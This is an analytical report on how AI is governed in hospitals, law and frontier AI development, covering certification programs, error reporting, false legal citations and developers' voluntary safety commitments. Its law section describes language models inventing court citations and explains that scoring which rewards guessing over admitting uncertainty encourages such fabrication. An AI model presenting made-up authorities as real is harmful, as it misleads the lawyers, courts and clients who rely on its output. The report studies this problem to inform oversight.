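Suppose a vendor sells a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it gives no warning for 90% of patients who don't have sepsis. The vendor measured both in intensive care units where 20% of patients had sepsis. The 80-bed hospital wants to use the tool on its general wards, where 2% of patients have sepsis.

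| For every 1,000 patients | If 20% have sepsis | If 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 180 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 31% | 84% |

The tool works equally well in both places by the vendor's measures, but more than two-thirds of its warnings are correct in intensive care, compared with fewer than one in six on the wards. Ward nurses may start to ignore all of them, including the 18 correct ones. Even with honest test results from the vendor, the hospital wouldn't foresee this unless it knew how common sepsis was among its own patients.

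The hospital could set the tool to warn only when the signs are stronger. If that lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 98%, the tool would give 14 correct warnings and about 20 false ones per 1,000 patients. Nearly 60% of the warnings would still be false, and the tool would miss six cases instead of two. Whether this is an improvement depends on how quickly nurses would notice those six patients without a warning.

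Sensitivity and specificity can also differ from what a vendor reports. University of Michigan researchers used data from their own hospital's patients to test the sepsis model sold by Epic, the leading maker of hospital record software. They reported in 2021 that, at the warning level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

A small hospital can do the arithmetic in the table, but it will struggle to measure sensitivity. If it reviews 1,000 past patients, it will find about 20 with sepsis. If the tool flagged 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68% to 99%, so the tool could be excellent or poor. To find 200 cases, the hospital would need the records of 10,000 patients, which would take two and a half years to accumulate at 4,000 admissions a year. Someone would also have to decide which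 of those patients really had sepsis.

Testing for bias is even harder. If a quarter of the 20 patients with sepsis are over 80, the hospital has only five cases to judge the tool's performance in that age group. A tool that detects only 60% of sepsis cases in older patients would catch at least four of the five about a third of the time. Hospitals can avoid this problem by pooling their records, which gives those in large systems an advantage.

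### How many hospitals test their tools

A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested it locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. It used the 2023 round of the same hospital survey, with answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. The results depend on how researchers count, because a hospital with ten tools might test only one. The 2024 round allows a comparison.

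| Hospitals using predictive AI that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to those for hospitals that tested most or all of their models. The share that tested anything barely changed in a year, but more hospitals were testing thoroughly, so hospitals were already improving before the Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance. In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI also said that a committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it, so many already had the kind of formal governance structure that the guidance later recommended.

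Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals with high profit margins, hospitals in larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test their predictive AI models locally. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Poorer hospitals are therefore less likely to have these tools, and less likely to test them if they do. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were more likely to test locally than those that used AI for outpatient follow-up. One example of a follow-up tool is a readmission score that guides phone calls to discharged patients.

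These figures may overstate how much testing takes place. Hospitals report on themselves, and nobody checks their answers. In 2024, 15% didn't know whether their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had been tested for bias. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals can also count tests on data from the wider health system, so a rural hospital can truthfully answer yes if its parent organization tested the tool on patients in a city.

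The survey questions about testing also cover only predictive AI, while hospitals have been adopting generative AI faster. In 2024, 32% of hospitals used generative AI built into their health records, and another 25% planned to within a year. By 2025, 61% had it, slightly more than those plans implied, or 77% including tools outside the records system. Richwine and colleagues warn that this pace makes effective oversight harder to develop. Testing a note-writing tool also takes a different method because a note can't simply be right or wrong. Someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count what the tool omitted or made up.

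Physicians also use AI widely. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) quotes Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, as saying that more than 80% use it in professional settings. He did not say how often or for which tasks.

### From guidance to a certificate

The Joint Commission began work on its guidance by meeting with health care groups in September 2024 and then surveyed the hospitals it accredits. CHAI contributed technical expertise. When the two bodies published the result on September 17, 2025, Perlin called it guidance for organizations "to self-govern with AI" (Coalition for Health AI, 2025).

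The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* contains some specific advice. For example, contracts with vendors should forbid anyone to identify patients from anonymous data, and hospitals should reserve the right to audit how vendors use the data. Hospitals should also agree with the vendor on who will monitor the tool, and ask to be told about updates that might require retesting. The advice on bias is looser. Hospitals should have a process for dealing with relevant biases "when possible," so a hospital that finds testing impossible can easily comply without it.

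CHAI also offers a model card, a standard form on which a vendor can describe a tool's known risks, biases and limits. The card could partly replace the expiring federal disclosure requirement, but only if hospitals ask for it and vendors agree to fill it in.

CHAI then wrote a set of more detailed playbooks with the help of more than 100 health care organizations, including community health centers. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects, which range from a written AI policy to the management of outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched its certificate a few days later, in June 2026. An applicant must show that it has arrangements in five areas:

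- **Governance:** written policies on which uses of AI it permits and prohibits, with people responsible for oversight.
- **Data management:** safeguards for patients' privacy and health data.
- **Risk and bias:** a plan for finding and reducing both.
- **Monitoring:** a process for checking whether its tools are safe and effective.
- **Transparency and training:** training for staff, and support for informing patients about AI and obtaining consent.

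Any health care organization can apply for the Joint Commission's AI certification, even if the commission doesn't accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate covers how an organization governs AI and does not approve any product. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that it doesn't assess whether a particular use of AI is appropriate either. A certified hospital could still run the sepsis tool on its general wards with 84% false alarms, provided it had a sound process for monitoring the tool. A vendor that sells a product to a certified hospital can't truthfully advertise the product as certified on that basis.

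### How the first certified health system passed

Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, announced on July 29, 2026 that it was the first to earn the certificate. Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer, said in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) that the Joint Commission used the same method as in its hospital inspections. Its assessor picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, the data the network had used to evaluate the tool and the network's rating of the risks.

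The assessor then asked staff whether they knew the tool existed, whether they used it and whether they followed it blindly. An emergency nurse explained that she treated its output as one more piece of information, like a patient's white blood cell count. Such interviews can show that a hospital has adopted a policy without following it, because coaching every nurse is harder than writing a good policy. But the method depends on a complete inventory, since an assessor can't choose a tool that the hospital left off the list or doesn't know its staff are using.

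The certificate is clearly evidence of adoption on paper, the second of the four levels. The interviews offer some evidence of changed practice, the third level, but they describe what staff do and don't establish that the program changed it. Klein said that AI had been part of the network's identity for years before the program existed and that its culture was "deeply rooted in governance." This suggests a selection effect. The first applicant to fail a review, correct its faults and pass would provide better evidence that the program changes practice.

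Nobody has yet shown that certified hospitals harm fewer patients. Third-party certification of management systems brought no detectable improvement in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which is a reason for caution. But the Joint Commission's assessors look at real tools and talk to the people who use them, so they may notice more than an auditor who reads only policies. They could learn more by asking to see a test that went badly and how the hospital responded.

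Certification also gives patients less information than they might expect. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, but patients who don't know that AI drafted their medical notes may not think to ask.

### URAC's accreditation of developers and users

URAC launched an AI accreditation in 2025. It reviews developers as well as users, so it can reach the vendors that the Joint Commission's certificate leaves out. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) names the first three organizations to earn it, in August 2026. None of the three is a hospital: Guidehealth makes software for managing the care of large groups of patients, RediMinds uses AI to help settle payment disputes, and SandsRx is a specialty pharmacy.

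Like the Joint Commission, URAC examines how an organization manages AI in its daily work, including how it handles risks and monitors its tools. Pennic reports that the review led RediMinds to adopt formal rules on "shadow AI," AI that employees use without the company's approval. The company restricted what staff could enter into public chatbots and disclosed more about its own use of AI.

A rule against pasting patient records into a public chatbot could prevent a privacy breach, so RediMinds reaches at least the second level of evidence, and the third if its employees obey the rule. The change is also better evidence of URAC's influence than a certificate for an organization that already met every requirement. But this is a single case from a company that wanted to pass, and the change concerned privacy, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

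A hospital could ask its vendors for URAC accreditation and seek the Joint Commission's certificate for itself, but someone would still have to test any AI tool it bought on the hospital's own patients.

### Whether Medicare gives the Joint Commission's certificate extra weight

Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or through accreditation by a Medicare-approved private body, such as the Joint Commission. A hospital that found the Joint Commission's requirements too demanding could therefore switch to a state inspection or another approved accreditor. Changing accreditors takes work, so few hospitals would do it over a modest rule about AI, but more might over an expensive one.

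The AI certificate has no formal connection with any of this, so any extra influence it has comes from what hospitals expect to happen later. The National Law Review said the 2025 guidance would probably inform future accreditation. A hospital manager who believes this has a reason to prepare early, especially since the same organization will inspect the hospital again.

There are also reasons to doubt that mandatory AI standards are coming. The Joint Commission removed about 700 requirements from its hospital program, effective January 2026, after years of complaints about the burden. Adding a long list for AI would go against that policy. The Joint Commission also accredits hospitals on Medicare's behalf and needs Medicare's periodic approval to continue. Leaders of the federal health department, which runs Medicare, have attacked CHAI as a threat to startups. The Joint Commission's role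 in Medicare makes its recommendations hard for hospitals to ignore, but it also gives those officials some influence over the Joint Commission.

Researchers could measure the effect by comparing similar hospitals with different accreditors. If hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission apply for the certificate far more often, expectations about accreditation may be part of the reason, although familiarity with the Commission's inspectors could also explain the difference.

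### How radiologists track AI in use

Radiologists have more experience with AI than most physicians, and their tools are the ones the FDA is most likely to have reviewed. In 2024 their professional society, the American College of Radiology, began recognizing imaging sites that manage AI well. A recognized site keeps an inventory of its AI tools and has a group that oversees AI. It also chooses tools carefully, trains its staff and monitors the tools' performance. The program resembles the Joint Commission's certificate but covers a single specialty.

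The society also runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects data on how AI tools perform on real patients. When a tool checks a brain scan for bleeding, for example, the registry receives the tool's answer and the radiologist's report, along with details such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. Software extracts the radiologist's conclusion and checks whether it agrees with the AI's. A site can then see whether agreement has dropped since an update or is lower on one scanner than on another. It can also compare its results with those of other sites.

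Monitoring imaging AI takes relatively little extra work because a radiologist reads the scan anyway. A readmission score is harder to monitor once a hospital uses it, because staff act on its warnings. If a nurse telephones a high-risk patient and notices that he is taking the wrong pills, she may prevent the readmission, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. The score therefore appears less accurate as nurses prevent more of the readmissions it predicts.

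Agreement with a radiologist doesn't prove that the AI is right, though. Suppose 100 patients have bleeding in the brain. The AI detects 90, and the radiologists confirm all 90. The radiologists also find six of the ten it missed, but overlook the other four. The registry would record only 96 patients with bleeding and put the AI's sensitivity at 94% (90 of 96) instead of 90%. Radiologists who see the AI's answer first may also be too quick to accept it, which would hide more of its mistakes. Following up patients who return with a bleed that nobody reported would reveal some of these cases.

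The registry gives hospitals what they need to reach the third level of evidence, because a site that sees a tool's performance decline can change how it uses the tool or turn it off. Site recognition shows only that a site has the right arrangements. To show that the registry changes practice, the society would have to report how often sites act on a bad result. Because participation is voluntary, sites that submit data may already be more careful, so their results may not apply to imaging centers that never check how their tools perform.

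### ECRI's collection of AI errors

Testing and monitoring will miss some faults, which staff may discover only when something goes wrong. In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health workers can use it to report an AI tool that gave a wrong answer or behaved unsafely, even if someone caught the error before it reached a patient.

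Reporting to ECRI is free and, as the 2025 guidance recommends, confidential. ECRI says that its clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a danger, ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators and recommends what to do. A hospital that discovers a faulty update could therefore protect patients at hundreds of other hospitals without publicizing its own mistake.

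Staff have to notice an AI error before they can report it. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate of harm, and people who had seen problems may have been more willing to answer. But the 35% who were unsure suggest that even managers responsible for safety often can't tell whether AI has made a mistake.

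Staff are especially unlikely to report a readmission score that wrongly rates a patient as low risk. They see a sick patient return and have no reason to suspect the software unless someone looks up the earlier score. Hospitals could find such cases by checking the scores of all patients who came back within a month.

People also keep quiet about errors they do notice. ECRI's explanation is that reporting systems are often too complicated and staff don't feel safe speaking up (TechTarget, 2026). ECRI ranks the use of AI in diagnosis as the top threat to patient safety in 2026 and the failure to recognize and report harm as the fifth. A 2005 federal law protects many reports to certified patient safety organizations from use in lawsuits. ECRI runs one such organization with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices and encourages hospitals to report there as well.

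The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a tool is. If ECRI received 40 reports about a tool that drafted 2 million notes and 10 about another that drafted 100,000, the first would have four times as many reports but only 20 per million notes, compared with 100 per million for the second. Even those rates could mislead if one tool's users report more readily. An increase in reports after August 2026 could mean that AI is causing more errors, that staff have become better at spotting them, or that more people have heard of the network.

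ECRI therefore can't tell from its program alone whether harm is falling, which is the fourth level of evidence. The program can still reduce harm, because a single well-investigated report may reveal a dangerous fault. ECRI could show this by publishing how many of its AI warnings led a vendor to fix a product, and how many hospitals had used the faulty version.

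## AI in legal practice: professional guidance and false citations

If a lawyer relies on AI and cites a court decision that doesn't exist, anyone with access to legal records can catch the error. By contrast, a hospital may never find out that a readmission score misjudged a patient. Lawyers also need a license and owe written duties to clients and courts, and judges can fine them. The legal profession is therefore a good case for studying what guidance on AI adds when penalties already exist.

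### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. American citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page and a year, so a model can easily produce one that looks right and matches no real decision. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348." There is a decision at that place in the law reports, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

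Training can encourage such guesses. Suppose a test awards a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that guesses on 100 hard questions and gets ten right scores 10, while one that answers "I don't know" to all of them scores zero. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed the correct answer from 1,670 multiple-choice questions about court decisions and added the option "none of these." Six text-generating models still picked a wrong decision on 38% to 86% of the questions. The test used low reasoning settings and several small, cheap models, so the strongest models may do better.

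Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the early versions were false, compared with 1.23% from a version released in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate.

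Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up these citations, since a false one discredits the other side. It takes longer to catch a real decision cited for something it doesn't support, because someone has to read the decision. Research tools that search a legal database before answering can still make this mistake. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial tools of this kind gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

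### What the American Bar Association told lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest voluntary society of lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2025) describes it as a response to new ethical questions, including those raised by false citations. The ABA's ethics committee applied five familiar duties, among others, to the new tools:

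- **Competence:** Lawyers should understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output. How much checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task.
- **Confidentiality:** Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its users, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the contract is not enough.
- **Candor:** Lawyers must not make false statements to a court, and must correct any they have made.
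- **Supervision:** Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained.
- **Fair fees:** A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes drafting with AI can charge for those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved.

Nobody can suspend a lawyer for violating the opinion itself. The ABA writes model rules of conduct, and each state adopts its own binding version, which the state's highest court usually enforces. In federal courts, Rule 11 separately requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports a filing before they sign it.

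These duties are older than ChatGPT, and judges could enforce them without the opinion. In June 2023, more than a year before the opinion appeared, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, where two lawyers had filed a brief full of invented cases. The opinion added an explanation of what the duties require of someone using AI.

Bar associations or courts in 38 states have since issued AI policies, rules or guidance, according to R Street, a think tank. One federal court district in Texas requires a notice on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Florida has gone beyond advice with a court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

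### Guidance in England and Wales

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, issued guidance in January 2024. It told barristers that they could use language models responsibly but had to verify the output and protect confidential information. Like the ABA's opinion, the guidance was not binding, and the Bar Council stated that it did not bind the profession's regulator either.

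In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor admitted relying on his client's research. The senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, reviewed the guidance and concluded that it was insufficient "on its own". She wanted the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps to ensure lawyers followed it, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators.

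False citations have continued to appear. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported in October that his list of suspected and confirmed British cases had reached 100.

### From an AI draft to a suspension in Ohio

In 2024 Arleesha Wilson, a lawyer in Cleveland, sued the city on behalf of a security company. The case moved to federal court, and in April 2025 the city asked the judge to dismiss it. Wilson used AI to draft her reply. About two weeks after she filed it, the city told the court that four of the cases she had cited didn't exist and that some of her quotations weren't in the decisions she had named. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes what followed.

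The judge gave Wilson until September to supply the four cases or explain why she couldn't. Wilson sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. At a hearing, she at first refused to admit that the cases were invented and offered three others, some with similar names. She didn't say that she had used AI and couldn't find the cases until the judge questioned her. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven real decisions.

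In October 2025 the judge ordered Wilson to pay $7,500 within 30 days and to send the order to her client and the Cleveland bar association. She agreed to pay $250 a month, which would have taken two and a half years, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely.

The suspension was for more than the false citations. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, including one in which a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against Wilson. Her case shows that the profession may act slowly even when an opponent finds an invented citation quickly. About 19 months passed between the city's request to dismiss and the suspension, and she could have kept taking clients for most of that time.

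### Who files false citations and what it costs them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions about false material generated by AI. It had 2,334 entries worldwide by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged, but he can't count false citations that nobody noticed. Many of the listed decisions led to a warning and no penalty.

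Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the list's 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the rest involved others, such as judges and expert witnesses. The entries involving lawyers rose steeply:

| Year of decision | American entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
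| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Only 158 of the lawyers' entries included a dollar amount. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these amounts mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the entries. They are more lenient with people who represent themselves. Among the 50 latest entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, 9 of the 18 involving lawyers had a monetary penalty, compared with none of the 28 involving self-represented people.

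Judges often punish lawyers more severely for how they respond to an error than for the error itself. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case by ruling against his side. The lawyer then gave those who had exposed him the "runaround" over their legal costs.

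Judges can also soften a penalty. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires notice to the state bar (Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*). Earlier, in April 2026, a federal judge in northern California fined another lawyer $1,001, one dollar above that amount.

A typical fine may be too small to change the behavior of a lawyer who thinks only about money. Suppose she works for a flat fee, and checking a brief takes two hours that she could spend on other work worth $600. If the fine is $3,000, checking saves her money only when the chance of being fined for an unchecked brief is above 20%. Most lawyers have more to lose than the fine, because a published order can drive away clients. But no penalty deters a lawyer who doesn't know that AI tools invent cases, and guidance could help by telling lawyers about the problem.

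### Whether the rising counts show that guidance failed

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite formal opinions, court orders and ethics courses. Nearly all the American entries involving lawyers came after the ABA's opinion. Guidance may still have helped, because the number of errors can rise even while lawyers become more careful. If they filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contained a false citation, there would be 100 bad briefs. If they filed 40,000 the next year and the rate fell to 0.5%, there would be 200.

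AI use in legal work has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, found that the share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from almost zero before AI writing tools were available to more than 18% in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Both estimates for court filings depend on AI-detection software, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy rely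 on didn't include legal text.

*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil cases, found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before generative AI became widespread to 16.9% afterward. Professional guidance isn't addressed to people who represent themselves, so the 885 entries involving them aren't evidence that it failed.

The 361 entries up to early October 2026 correspond to about 465 a year. If half of the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States use AI at work, courts catch, very roughly, one in 1,400 of these users each year. If only a fifth of those users file documents in court, the figure is one in 280. The true rate could be far higher than either estimate, because courts miss some false citations. Better detection would also raise the count without any change in lawyers' conduct, and opponents and judges now know what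 to look for.

The quarterly count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, neither guidance nor fines explain most of the decline. His explanation doesn't conflict with the high error rate of GPT-5.1, because developers have released several newer models since.

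Part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. Charlotin's list had 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now has 944 from before 2026 (the current total minus the four quarterly figures), so about a quarter of them were missing at the time. If the figure for the third quarter of 2026 is incomplete to the same degree, the true number is about 500 and there has been no decline. The type of error may also be changing. When Demir consulted the list, 933 of its 2,203 cases involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support.

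These figures cannot isolate the effect of guidance, because the ABA addressed lawyers everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Florida's rule would be easier to evaluate. Researchers could check every citation in random samples of lawyers' filings from Florida and from similar states without such a rule, before and after the rule took effect. This would also reveal errors that opponents and judges missed.

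### What law firms changed

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a brief with quotations that didn't exist. When told of the error, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

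This looks like symbolic adoption, at least by one lawyer, but a single failure can't show that the training was useless. If the training led ten of his colleagues to catch false citations before filing, court opinions would not mention those citations.

Some firms changed because a judge ordered them to, but such orders reach only firms that have already been caught. In May 2026 a federal court in Maine required a firm to adopt new procedures as part of a sanction, and in June a federal appeals court imposed a two-year certification requirement on a firm whose lawyers it had suspended for six months.

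Surveys of the profession have covered which AI tools lawyers use more than how they check the results. It would be more useful for researchers to ask who opened each cited decision before the last brief was filed, and whether the firm kept a record. Malpractice insurers could ask the same question when a firm renews its policy, and charge more if the firm can't answer. Harvard's insurer had a similar financial interest in safer anesthesia, but it is unclear whether insurers' questions have changed how law firms check citations.

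## AI developers' joint commitments and outside checks

A hospital can't check a language model as fully as a judge can check a lawyer's citation. Suppose the vendor of the 80-bed hospital's referral-letter assistant built it on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The hospital can check the assistant's summaries against the letters. But it can't find out what data the developer trained the model on, how the model behaved in unpublished safety tests, or how well the developer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The vendor often knows no more than the hospital, because it only pays for access to the model.

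Developers can show outsiders much more if they choose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Hospitals have no such access, so they depend on developers' promises and on the few outsiders who can check those promises.

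### How researchers scored the White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%).

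| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
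| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 17% figure comes from the paper's summary. The figure in its results section is 23%, apparently because Palantir gets full marks for protecting weights in one set of scores and zero in the other.

One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who try to prevent misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model and authorized their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Anthropic described faster safety work as a company goal but failed because the researchers found no evidence about the team's powers. Two researchers scored every company independently and initially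 agreed on 76% of all scores. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

A zero meant only that the researchers hadn't found enough public evidence. Anthropic may have had a powerful trust and safety team that it never described publicly. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and a company that explained exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves steal them.

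Some companies got points too easily. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies whose models don't produce images or sound received all four points for marking such content automatically. Without those four, Anthropic would have 20 of 26 points (77%) instead of 24 of 30 (80%).

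The scores also can't show what difference the pledge made. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they had reason to do that anyway to attract customers. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

Later assessments used different tests, and the results were not much better. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a team that included two of the same researchers, gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. It had added new indicators and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop doesn't prove that any particular company had become more secretive. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, gave no company an overall grade above C+. It also sent companies a survey, which can reveal unpublished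 practices. In the answers it released (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early and final versions of its o3 model. Such answers are again self-reported, though in this case the named testers could contradict a false one.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium for the safe development of the most advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety policies into practice. In March 2025 it announced that all members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Keeping this information confidential may make members more willing to admit problems, as it did among nuclear operators, but it also prevents deployers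 from learning what the members tell one another.

The Forum's six members took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have contributed by giving its members guidance that smaller companies had to develop themselves. Membership also counted toward two of the 30 indicators, because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information, but those indicators can explain at most 6.7 percentage points of the gap of almost 34.

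Selection effects could explain much of the rest. All six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, and those seven averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The seventh, Inflection, was not in the Forum and scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. The members were also large companies that built their own models, so they had more people to write safety documents and more commitments that applied to their work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders. Comparing their scores from before and after that date might have shown some effect of membership, but the study scored each company only once.

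### What companies did after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine, including Google and OpenAI, had also made the White House commitments. The other seven included France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu and South Korea's Naver. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

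This commitment was more demanding than a promise to do research or share information, because a company might have to give up a product. But each company set its own limits and could revise its framework later. Many published safety policies, and in December 2025 METR updated a comparison of their common elements. Similar policies make companies easier to compare, but they are evidence only that companies adopted the commitments on paper.

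Competition soon affected the promises. OpenAI wrote in its revised framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Thomas reported that Anthropic later gave up its safety guarantee for new models because competitors had made no such promise. If every developer reserves the right to follow the others, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Still, a company can reasonably argue that holding back a model makes nobody safer if a less careful rival releases a similar one.

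Anthropic did accept more outside review. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was low. METR then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Such a review shows readers where an outside expert disagrees with the company, but it can't replace a promise to stop, because the company still decides how to respond.

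### What the Paris Call requires

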